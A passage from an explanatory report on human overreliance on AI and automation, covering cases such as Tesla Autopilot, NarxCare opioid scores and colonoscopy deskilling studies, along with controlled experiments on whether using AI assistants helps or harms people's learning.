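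In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a review of whether the remedy worked. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the agency knew of at least 20 crashes involving updated cars, and its own tests with the camera covered found no difference in when driver warnings began. The tests are stronger evidence than the crashes, at least for cars with a covered camera, because 20 crashes among two million cars could happen even if the update had made drivers considerably more careful. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Drivers who tend to look away may be especially unlikely to keep a feature that stops them. It is unclear whether NHTSA has finished the review.

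### A score that doctors dare not ignore

NarxCare software analyses a prescription database and gives each patient a risk score for opioid misuse and overdose. Its maker says the score should inform a doctor's decision, not determine it. According to Hoffmann, doctors find it hard to treat the score as advice. Many US states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the program before they prescribe or dispense controlled drugs. In some states, police can search the data without a warrant and use it to prosecute doctors as well as patients.

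Suppose a doctor disagrees with the scores of 500 patients over her career and is right about all of them. If each override carries a 1-in-500 chance of an investigation that could end in the loss of her licence, she can expect to face one. If she is cautious and follows the scores instead, the patients she turns away are left in pain, but that is much less likely to get her investigated.

Hoffmann reports that prescriptions have fallen, even for people who need them, and that patients with chronic pain or several severe illnesses have had more pain and a worse quality of life as a result. It is hard to say how much of this the score caused. The same laws and prosecutions would have made doctors more cautious even without the software, although a high score on file probably makes a prescription look harder to defend.

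This case fits the usual account of overreliance poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues write that researchers broadly agree that overreliance is unintentional and comes from misplaced trust or expectations. But a doctor who protects her licence by following a score she thinks is wrong does so deliberately, and making her more attentive would not change her choice.

### Why some remedies backfire

Studies that Hoffmann cites found that explanations from the machine, an obvious remedy, sometimes made cognitive biases worse. One likely reason is that an explanation can be true and still support a wrong answer. If the triage tool's explanation for ranking the breathless man ninth is that he had a normal temperature and no chest pain, the nurse has two facts to agree with and may pay less attention to his breathing. The problem may be greater with language models. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that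 citations, orderly structure and a confident tone can make an answer seem authoritative whether or not it is correct.

Some designs vary the explanation, for example by showing alternative answers when the machine's confidence is low. This could help reviewers decide where to spend their time, but it depends on a reliable measure of confidence, which Ibrahim and colleagues say is still hard to obtain from language models.

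Training can also make people trust AI too little, as in the research Hoffmann cites on users who knew more about AI and were too distrustful of it. Suppose a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100. A sceptical reviewer corrects four of its five errors but also overturns ten of its correct answers, which leaves 89 right, fewer than if she had accepted everything. Trainers should therefore measure the accuracy of the final decisions, because she would score well on a count of how often people challenge the tool.

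Attention monitoring suits drivers better than doctors, because a camera can detect whether a driver is looking at the road. But a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Monitoring may also encourage reliance if drivers begin to wait for a warning before watching the road.

Slowing people down through the interface can also change how much they rely on a machine, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. A hospital could make the nurse enter her own ranking before she sees the tool's, which should reduce anchoring but would take some extra time with every patient. This would do little for the doctor with the opioid score, who already has her own opinion. She would need legal protection for overriding the score when she records a good reason.

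### What accident files leave out

Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three agreed. The yearly number of overreliance incidents rose as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of the total over the decade to 2025. The label covered people who relied on a system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". This definition would include both a nurse who could have spotted an error but didn't look and a nurse who looked but no longer knew what to look for.

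The files behind such counts have the same limitation. A car's records can show that the driver didn't brake, but they seldom show how he would have driven the same stretch of road with Autopilot off. Most drivers probably could have managed it, since they learned to drive without Autopilot, but that is an assumption. Similarly, a prescription record doesn't show what the doctor would have prescribed if no one could prosecute her.

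Testing a supervisor with the machine switched off after an accident is unlikely to show whether they had lost skill. A nurse who knows that a patient has died will be unusually careful, and a poor result could come from stress as easily as from lost skill.

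## Skill loss in working professionals: evidence from field studies

To separate lost skill from poor attention, researchers need to watch professionals do their ordinary work without their automated tools, preferably not right after someone has been hurt. Employers sometimes create these conditions unintentionally, such as when a hospital uses a tool only on some days, a company drops its software, or an AI assistant goes down for an afternoon while customers keep writing in.

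### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation should erode skill. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand well enough to program, which tend to be the routine parts. The operator is left to watch the system and take over when it fails. But the routine work had maintained her skill, because she practised every day and saw the results. After some years of watching, a once-experienced operator may effectively be inexperienced. When she does take over, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than she did on an ordinary day before automation.

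Bainbridge treated physical control and knowledge separately. A practised operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, while a rusty one overcorrects and can make a temperature swing up and down. Knowledge fades because people most easily recall what they use often. She also noted that even an operator whose skill is intact, if called in by an alarm, must first work out what the furnace has been doing, which someone who had been running it by hand for an hour would already know.

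Her last irony is that the systems that rarely fail may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. In the triage example, one six-hour outage in three years gives the nurses only six hours of practice, and a manager looking at that record would see little reason to pay for drills.

Bainbridge reasoned from what psychologists knew about skill. Her argument implies that people who practise less will do worse when the machine stops, but she didn't estimate whether that would take three months or ten years.

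### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools can help by marking suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

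Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software then switched on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI during roughly the three months before and the three months after the tool's introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to the tool. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

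| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI, tool off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI, tool on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The fall in unaided detection is the difference between two proportions:

226/795 − 145/648 ≈ 0.0605

Its standard error, where p is each rate and n each number of examinations, is:

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] ≈ 0.0229

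The estimated fall is 6.05 percentage points, with an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points (0.0605 ± 1.96 × 0.0229). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, although its true size could be trivial or very large.

Budzyń and colleagues also adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms. With that adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma after the doctors' exposure to AI were 0.69 times the odds before (95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.89). For a patient whose chance of having an adenoma found was 28.4 per cent before, this implies a chance of about 21.5 per cent after.

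Detection of the more dangerous growths showed no such fall. Doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before, and found cancer in 8 of the 648 later examinations, compared with 6 of the 795 earlier ones. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* points out that cancers and large growths are easier to see. The numbers are also too small to rule out a change.

### Other explanations for the fall

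The result of a before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may differ from those who came before. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could have affected the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review that found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in this study, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

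The researchers did not have data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap, because doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas regardless of their skill. She also thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably remain after the adjustment.

The recorded differences between the groups explain little of the drop in detection. The later group had more men and more sedation, which Budzyń and colleagues say would normally raise detection. It was also younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones, so a drop of five percentage points in the share of older patients would lower the overall rate by only about one point. Unrecorded differences are a bigger concern, because the reason for the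 colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

The detection rate with AI is also hard to explain. An earlier trial found that this tool raised detection by about a fifth. If the doctors had kept their skill and seen similar patients, they should have found adenomas in about 34 per cent of examinations with AI. They found them in 25.3 per cent, which is lower than their rate before they had the tool, though that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps their skill fell too far for the tool to make up for it, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without AI. The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same winter without AI, so it can't show which explanation is right.

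The fall also varied greatly between centres.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, tool off | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | 8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | 0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | 12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | 3.8 |

Only the fall at Centre 3 is large enough on its own to distinguish from chance. The two centres that started highest fell furthest, which UCSF CODEX takes as a sign that the best performers are at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues mention another possible explanation, *regression to the mean*. A centre with an unusually good autumn is likely to have a more ordinary winter, with or without AI. That could explain why some centres fell more than others, but it explains the overall fall poorly, since nobody chose the four centres for having had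 a good autumn.

The fall in detection rate also varied between doctors. The rate fell by 15.1 points for the five female doctors, from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and by 2.9 points for the 14 male doctors, from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. The interval for the men runs from a fall of 8.0 points to a rise of 2.3. Much of the headline result therefore comes from five people. The regression let each doctor start from a different rate but apparently assumed that AI changed every doctor's odds by the same factor. If the effect varied between doctors, the published interval is probably too narrow.

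Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist in Philadelphia who was not involved in the study, told GI & Hepatology News that his own detection rate might vary by 8 per cent or more by chance in such a small set of cases. He is right about individual doctors, who averaged about 40 examinations each in the first period and fewer in the second. With 40 examinations and a true rate of 25 per cent, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. His objection is weaker for the combined figure, which uses 1,443 examinations.

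### Lost skill or changed habits

Budzyń and colleagues chose short periods to limit the effect of other changes, arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to shift much in three months. This is a reasonable defence against some rival explanations, but it also makes it harder to believe that AI could so quickly erode skills built up over 28 years.

The researchers' own explanation is closer to a change in attention than to a loss of skill. They suggest that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. In one laboratory study they cite, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy video when AI was marking growths. A doctor who is used to waiting for AI to mark growths may also search less when working without it, which resembles automation complacency that persists after the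 automation is gone. She would then find fewer adenomas, but she might recover her old detection rate within a week if someone reminded her to search.

In a letter that borrows the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who leave part of the watching to a tool can give more attention to other things, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is off or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it. Keeping separate records takes little effort and would have been useful in Poland, where researchers discovered the fall only by going through the files afterwards.

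Budzyń and Romańczyk had told GI & Hepatology News that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in their reply to the letters, written with Yuichi Mori, where they called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to find out whether the effect was real. They also agreed with critics that the effect might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, growths that are harder to spot and that the study had left out of its detection rate.

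If the effect is real, some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Mori notes in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that these trials may have compared doctors using AI with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined because they had used it. Zhou replies that nobody can judge this without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had used AI.

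### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

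| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the tool. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided detection rate differed significantly between the periods before and after they had the tool. Six of the 13 doctors had a lower rate at the end than at the start, five had a higher rate and two had about the same rate.

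Pedersen and colleagues attribute the contrast with Poland to the design of the studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If performance falls only while doctors keep switching between working with and without AI, the fall would appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one. On that reading, the Polish doctors had picked up a habit that they could lose again.

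The two results are also closer than their headlines suggest. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the tool than without it. If they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become reliant on it. Because the study counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, it could not detect a loss in doctors' ability to spot smaller ones.

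*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied one Japanese centre that put AI in half its examination rooms. Across 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors over three years, it found no decline in adenoma detection in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25 per cent improved even in those rooms, while the rest showed no significant change.

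*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the study reassuring but notes that its team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also mistakenly says that the Polish fall was sharpest among less experienced doctors, but the Polish study had none. Pedersen and colleagues raise the better objection that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and that steady improvement from practice could hide a loss from reliance on the tool.

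*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, questions whether the detection rate is a good measure. In the Japanese study, doctors without AI found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers as doctors with it. The letter suggests that the tool draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Patients weren't randomly assigned to rooms, so this needs confirming. But the detection rate counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one, which makes it an imperfect proxy for protecting patients from cancer. A stable rate is therefore weak evidence that doctors have kept the ability to find dangerous growths.

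Together, the three studies suggest that doctors' unaided performance may decline while they are using AI part of the time. They do not establish a lasting loss of ability.

### Accountants who lost their software

In 2018, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that when the system was gone, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

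The software handled fixed assets, the buildings and equipment a company owns for years. Suppose a firm buys a machine for $12,000 and expects to use it for ten years. An accountant may charge $1,200 a year against profits. If the firm sells the machine after four years for $5,000, its book value is $7,200, so she must record a loss of $2,200. The software had been taking care of which entries to make and when, which is harder than the arithmetic.

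Rinta-Kahila and colleagues developed the case further in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), where they described a loop. The software works, so the accountants rely on it and become complacent. They then pay less attention to what it does, make less effort to keep up their own knowledge and check its results less carefully. All three weaken their skills, which gives them more reason to rely on the software.

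Managers also contribute to the skill loss, because they see correct accounts every month and have no reason to pay for training in work the software does. New staff learn to operate the software from colleagues who are themselves forgetting what it does. Staff and managers may not notice the loss, because the quality of the accounts depends on the software as long as it runs.

The loop explains, as complacency alone does not, why the problem can keep growing without anyone making a new mistake. A firm could interrupt it, for example, by having someone do the calculations for a few assets by hand each quarter and compare the results with the software's. This would both exercise the skill and check the output.

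The case is good evidence of how skill loss can develop in an office, but it doesn't measure how common or how large such losses are, because it concerns one organisation and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Some forgetting is also normal when people haven't done a task for ten years, and it became a problem only when the firm needed the accountants to do the task again.

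### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have flown with extensive automation for decades, and airlines own simulators, so researchers can test pilots with the automation off. Budzyń and his co-authors, in their reply to critics, cited aviation as a field where too much automation had reduced manual skill. Their source, Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an approach flown by hand. Pilots from long-haul fleets, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than pilots from short-haul fleets.

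That fits Bainbridge's prediction, but it comes from comparing long-haul and short-haul pilots, not from following the same pilots as their practice declines. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as age and the aircraft they fly.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much of the automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the reasoning that manual flight requires. Some lost track of the aircraft's position without the moving map, were unsure what to do next on the route or failed to recognise that an instrument had broken.

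Those problems were related to how much the pilots kept thinking about the flight while the automation was running. A pilot who follows the route in her head while the automation flies still practises navigation, but one who thinks about something else does not. Automation may therefore erode reasoning through the same inattention that causes complacency. Drills in hand-flying alone would miss this weakness, so an airline would also need to take away the map and ask the pilots where they were.

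The study included only 16 pilots, so it can't show how widespread the problem is. But the distinction is useful outside aviation. In the triage example, nurses might pass a test on taking a pulse and measuring blood pressure even if they could no longer decide which of 12 patients should go first.

### Support agents who kept their gains

Some people are better at their job after using a machine than they were before. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company in *Generative AI at Work*. During customer chats, an AI assistant suggested replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with access to the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The gains were largest for less experienced and less skilled agents, while the best agents worked slightly faster but with a slight drop in quality.

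When the assistant went down, agents who had worked with it for a while still handled chats faster than they had before its introduction, so they kept part of their gains. Those who had followed its suggestions more closely seemed to keep more. The outages are a fairly good natural test because the agents didn't choose when they happened. If the assistant had simply been doing the work for the agents, their speed should have dropped back to its old level or below.

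The support agents' results probably differed from the accountants' partly because of what each group saw. A support agent reads a suggested answer dozens of times a day and has to decide whether to send it, so every chat contains a worked example. The accounting software produced a finished entry without anyone having to consider how to make it. New agents also knew little, so they had less skill to lose and could learn from the suggestions, while an accountant who already knows the rules gains nothing by watching software apply them. Among the Norwegian doctors, only the less experienced found more polyps with AI, which hints at the same pattern, though they did not clearly keep the gain.

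These outages were short, and the agents had used the assistant for only months. Speed is also a limited measure of skill, because an agent may have memorised the answers to the 50 most common questions without getting better at diagnosing a new fault. Still, the evidence refutes the idea that relying on AI always makes people worse at their work without it.

### Worry among health workers

Lenharo reports a 2026 survey of American health workers in which 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey doesn't show that any of them had lost a skill, and some may have been worried only because they had read about the Polish study.

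Survey results also depend on what is asked and who answers. In a survey of 124 endoscopists at American veterans' hospitals, only a quarter worried about overreliance on an AI colonoscopy tool, and nearly 78 per cent liked using it (AGA, *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). Neither figure helps much in predicting who will perform badly when the tool is unavailable. The accountants' case suggests that people can lose a skill without noticing, in which case the least worried might be the most affected.

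### When losing a skill does no harm

Most people have lost skills to machines without regretting it. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of mental arithmetic, whose loss matters less because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Reliability can be given a rough threshold. Let d be a doctor's detection rate before she had a tool, a her rate with it, and u her rate without it once she has come to rely on it. If the tool is available for a share s of her examinations, her patients are better off on average when:

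s·a + (1 − s)·u > d

For a tool that improves on her old rate, this rearranges to:

s > (d − u)/(a − u)

In an invented example, a doctor's detection rate is 28 per cent before the tool arrives, 34 per cent with it and 22 per cent without it afterwards. The tool's benefit outweighs the skill loss if it is working in more than half of her examinations, because (28 − 22)/(34 − 22) is one half. In the Polish figures, detection with the tool was lower than detection before it arrived, so no amount of availability would make up for the skill loss. This conclusion holds only if AI caused the fall in unaided detection.

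The formula counts every missed adenoma equally, which is fair for colonoscopy but not for a task in which failures cluster when they do the most harm. Lenharo notes that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way. A driver who loses the signal arrives late, but a lifeboat crew that loses it in fog may not find the boat that called for help. Only the crew therefore needs to practise with a chart, even though both have lost the same skill.

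A tool's reliability also depends on whether it will remain available. The accountants struggled once their employer stopped using the software, and this would have happened even if the software had never made an error. A hospital assessing a tool's reliability should therefore ask about the length of the contract as well as the error rate.

Language models are least likely to meet the condition that the lost skill is narrow. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these models could weaken critical reasoning, writing and judgement together, and that people need those abilities for much more than the task they have handed over. Weakened judgement makes it harder for a person to notice that the model is wrong, whereas someone who can't multiply can still check one calculator against another.

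A skill can also become unnecessary with time. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later they no longer need to, because surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. This is one surgeon's recollection of how things turned out, and for some of those years patients with complications still needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen.

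## Skill loss and failure to learn: evidence from controlled experiments

The Polish colonoscopy study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether AI or a busier winter had lowered the doctors' detection rates. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, then giving everyone the same test without AI. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike on average except in their access to AI, so a clear difference in test scores probably comes from that access.

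### What the final test measures

Scores from the assisted period are a poor measure of skill because they reflect the person and the tool together. A student who copies ten correct answers gets full marks whether or not she could have solved any of the problems.

The final test measures how well people work alone, but a gap between the groups can have more than one cause. Here are invented scores from two experiments, one with trainees and one with experienced staff.

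| | Before | After, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees who worked without AI | 40 | 60 |
| Trainees who worked with AI | 40 | 50 |
| Experienced staff who worked without AI | 80 | 80 |
| Experienced staff who worked with AI | 80 | 70 |

Both experiments end with the AI group ten points behind. The trainees lost no skill, but they learned half as much as they could have, which is a short-term version of never-skilling. The experienced staff lost skill they already had, which is deskilling. A researcher who tested people only at the end could not tell from the scores which had happened. People may also do worse because they stop trying, even though they still have the skill.

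Most trials recruit people who are learning or practising something and last minutes or hours. That is long enough to affect learning and effort, but an established skill probably takes much longer to fade. To measure that loss, researchers would need some experienced workers to use AI for months while others worked without it, and few employers would agree to that.

Researchers often express the gap as *Cohen's d*:

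d = (M_AI − M_control) / s

M is a group's average score and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve and d is −0.5, about 69 per cent of people in the control group score higher than the average person in the AI group.

### Engineers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, report a trial run through Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They recruited 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept running alongside other functions, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half could use an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. The others had only the instructions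 and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

Anthropic's post about the trial gives average quiz scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, a gap of 17 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin's paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. Either gap is large (d is about −0.74), but with 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 quiz points.

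The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of them completed the second task, while four of the engineers without AI ran out of time. A manager who looked only at the finished code would have preferred the AI group, even though it had learned less.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which involved finding and explaining errors in code. During the tasks, engineers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI. More of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these taught the engineers to debug. This is plausible, but the researchers had not planned the breakdown by question type, so the debugging result needs confirming. If it holds, it matters for oversight, because people who supervise AI-written code have to be able to see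 why it fails.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Style of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
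| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly above the engineers who had no AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. The engineers chose how to work, and those who asked about concepts may have been stronger programmers from the start, so the scores do not show that AI is harmless to people who ask for explanations. Anthropic says its analysis does not establish that the style of use caused the scores.

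Anthropic sells AI coding tools, and its post recommends "learning modes", including its own, so it has an interest in the idea that harm depends on how people use AI. The main result is less convenient for the company. Shen and Tamkin also registered their plan beforehand and published the annotated transcripts.

More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, although the post calls them "mostly junior". At every level of experience, those without AI scored higher on average. Some of the groups were tiny, but the results suggest that experienced people can also fail to learn something new when AI does it for them.

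### Fifteen minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 American adults, in which some participants had an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. In the first experiment, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, and one group could consult GPT-5 on the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone did the last three problems alone. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes.

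| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved, control group | d | Skipped after AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying. The check removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment gives a better estimate for fractions because it screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. In that experiment, the effect was less than half as large, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

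Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence, but nobody's pay depended on the answers, so some people may have skipped because they were annoyed at losing the AI's help. Skipping can explain only about half of the gap. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 17 percentage points fewer problems and skipped 9 points more. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, wrong answers would still account for the other 8 points. The control group had just practised on a dozen similar problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while some of the AI group had mostly asked the AI for help.

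In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints and 77 per cent for the control group. The 37 people who said they had not used the AI solved 89 per cent. The AI can't have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more motivated than the control group, although the three easy screening problems had shown no clear difference. The people who asked for answers may similarly have been less able or less motivated.

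The researchers asked participants not to use outside help, but people often ignore such requests. Among the people who were supposed to work without AI in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent used it in the first pilot and about 25 per cent in the second, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Cheating in Liu and colleagues' control group would have made the effect look larger, while cheating by the AI group on the last three problems would have made it look smaller.

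### A school in Turkey

Nearly 1,000 high-school students took part in the trial that Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details. Over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023, teachers reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam with problems similar to those they had practised. The school had already assigned students to ordinary classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three kinds of help with the practice problems:

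- *Control*: the textbook and course notes.
- *Open chatbot*: an interface to GPT-4, much like ChatGPT.
- *Guided tutor*: the same model, with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct solutions and students' common mistakes.

The table shows marks out of 100. The marks for the two AI groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the tool.

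| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (1% lower) |

The standard errors imply that the open chatbot lowered exam marks by between 1 and 10, and that the guided tutor's effect was between a loss of 3 marks and a gain of 2. The guided tutor therefore seems to have avoided most of the harm, but students who more than doubled their practice marks with it did no better in the exam than students with a textbook.

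The researchers concluded that the open chatbot had this effect mainly because students used it as a "crutch". Practice marks counted towards final grades, which gave students another reason to ask for answers. The chatbot may also have taught students wrong methods, as it was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. Its mistakes in reasoning clearly lowered students' practice marks on the problems concerned, but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems.

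The students who used the open chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the guided tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A school that relied on student feedback would have missed the problem, much as the accountants' managers did when the software kept producing correct accounts.

### When AI improves unaided work

Other trials have found that people learn more with AI. A review, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), describes one in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto. After a 15-minute lesson, they practised for about 20 minutes. One group could only browse the web, a second could use ChatGPT however they liked, and a third had ChatGPT with brief written advice on using it to learn. On a test without AI, the group given advice scored 0.86 standard deviations above the browsing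 group, so its average student did better than about four-fifths of the browsing group. The group that used ChatGPT without advice scored only 0.09 standard deviations above the browsing group, which is close to no effect.

The second and third groups differed only in the advice they received, which the researchers assigned at random. The trial is therefore better evidence than Shen and Tamkin's recordings that the way people use AI affects what they learn.

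Heavy AI assistance doesn't always harm learning, even among children. The same review describes a trial in which 69 learners aged 10 to 17 practised Python over ten sessions, some with Codex, an AI tool that writes code. Those with Codex did better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations, and about as well as the others on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were 0.41 standard deviations ahead at modifying code, though that difference was marginal.

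*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports another trial, in which 274 people practised mathematics. Those given hints from ChatGPT had learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those given no help. No help is easier to beat than the textbook and teacher that the control group had in Turkey.

In *Learning from the machine*, Chassagnon, Billet and colleagues (2023) split eight trainee radiologists into two groups of similar ability. One group read 200 chest X-rays with detection software as a second reader, and the other read the same images without it. The researchers concluded that the software was not an effective learning tool, but eight people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

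Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that the support agents kept some of their gains during outages because customers' reactions to their replies gave them useful feedback, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the practice. He acknowledges that this is still a hypothesis.

### Learning less or forgetting faster

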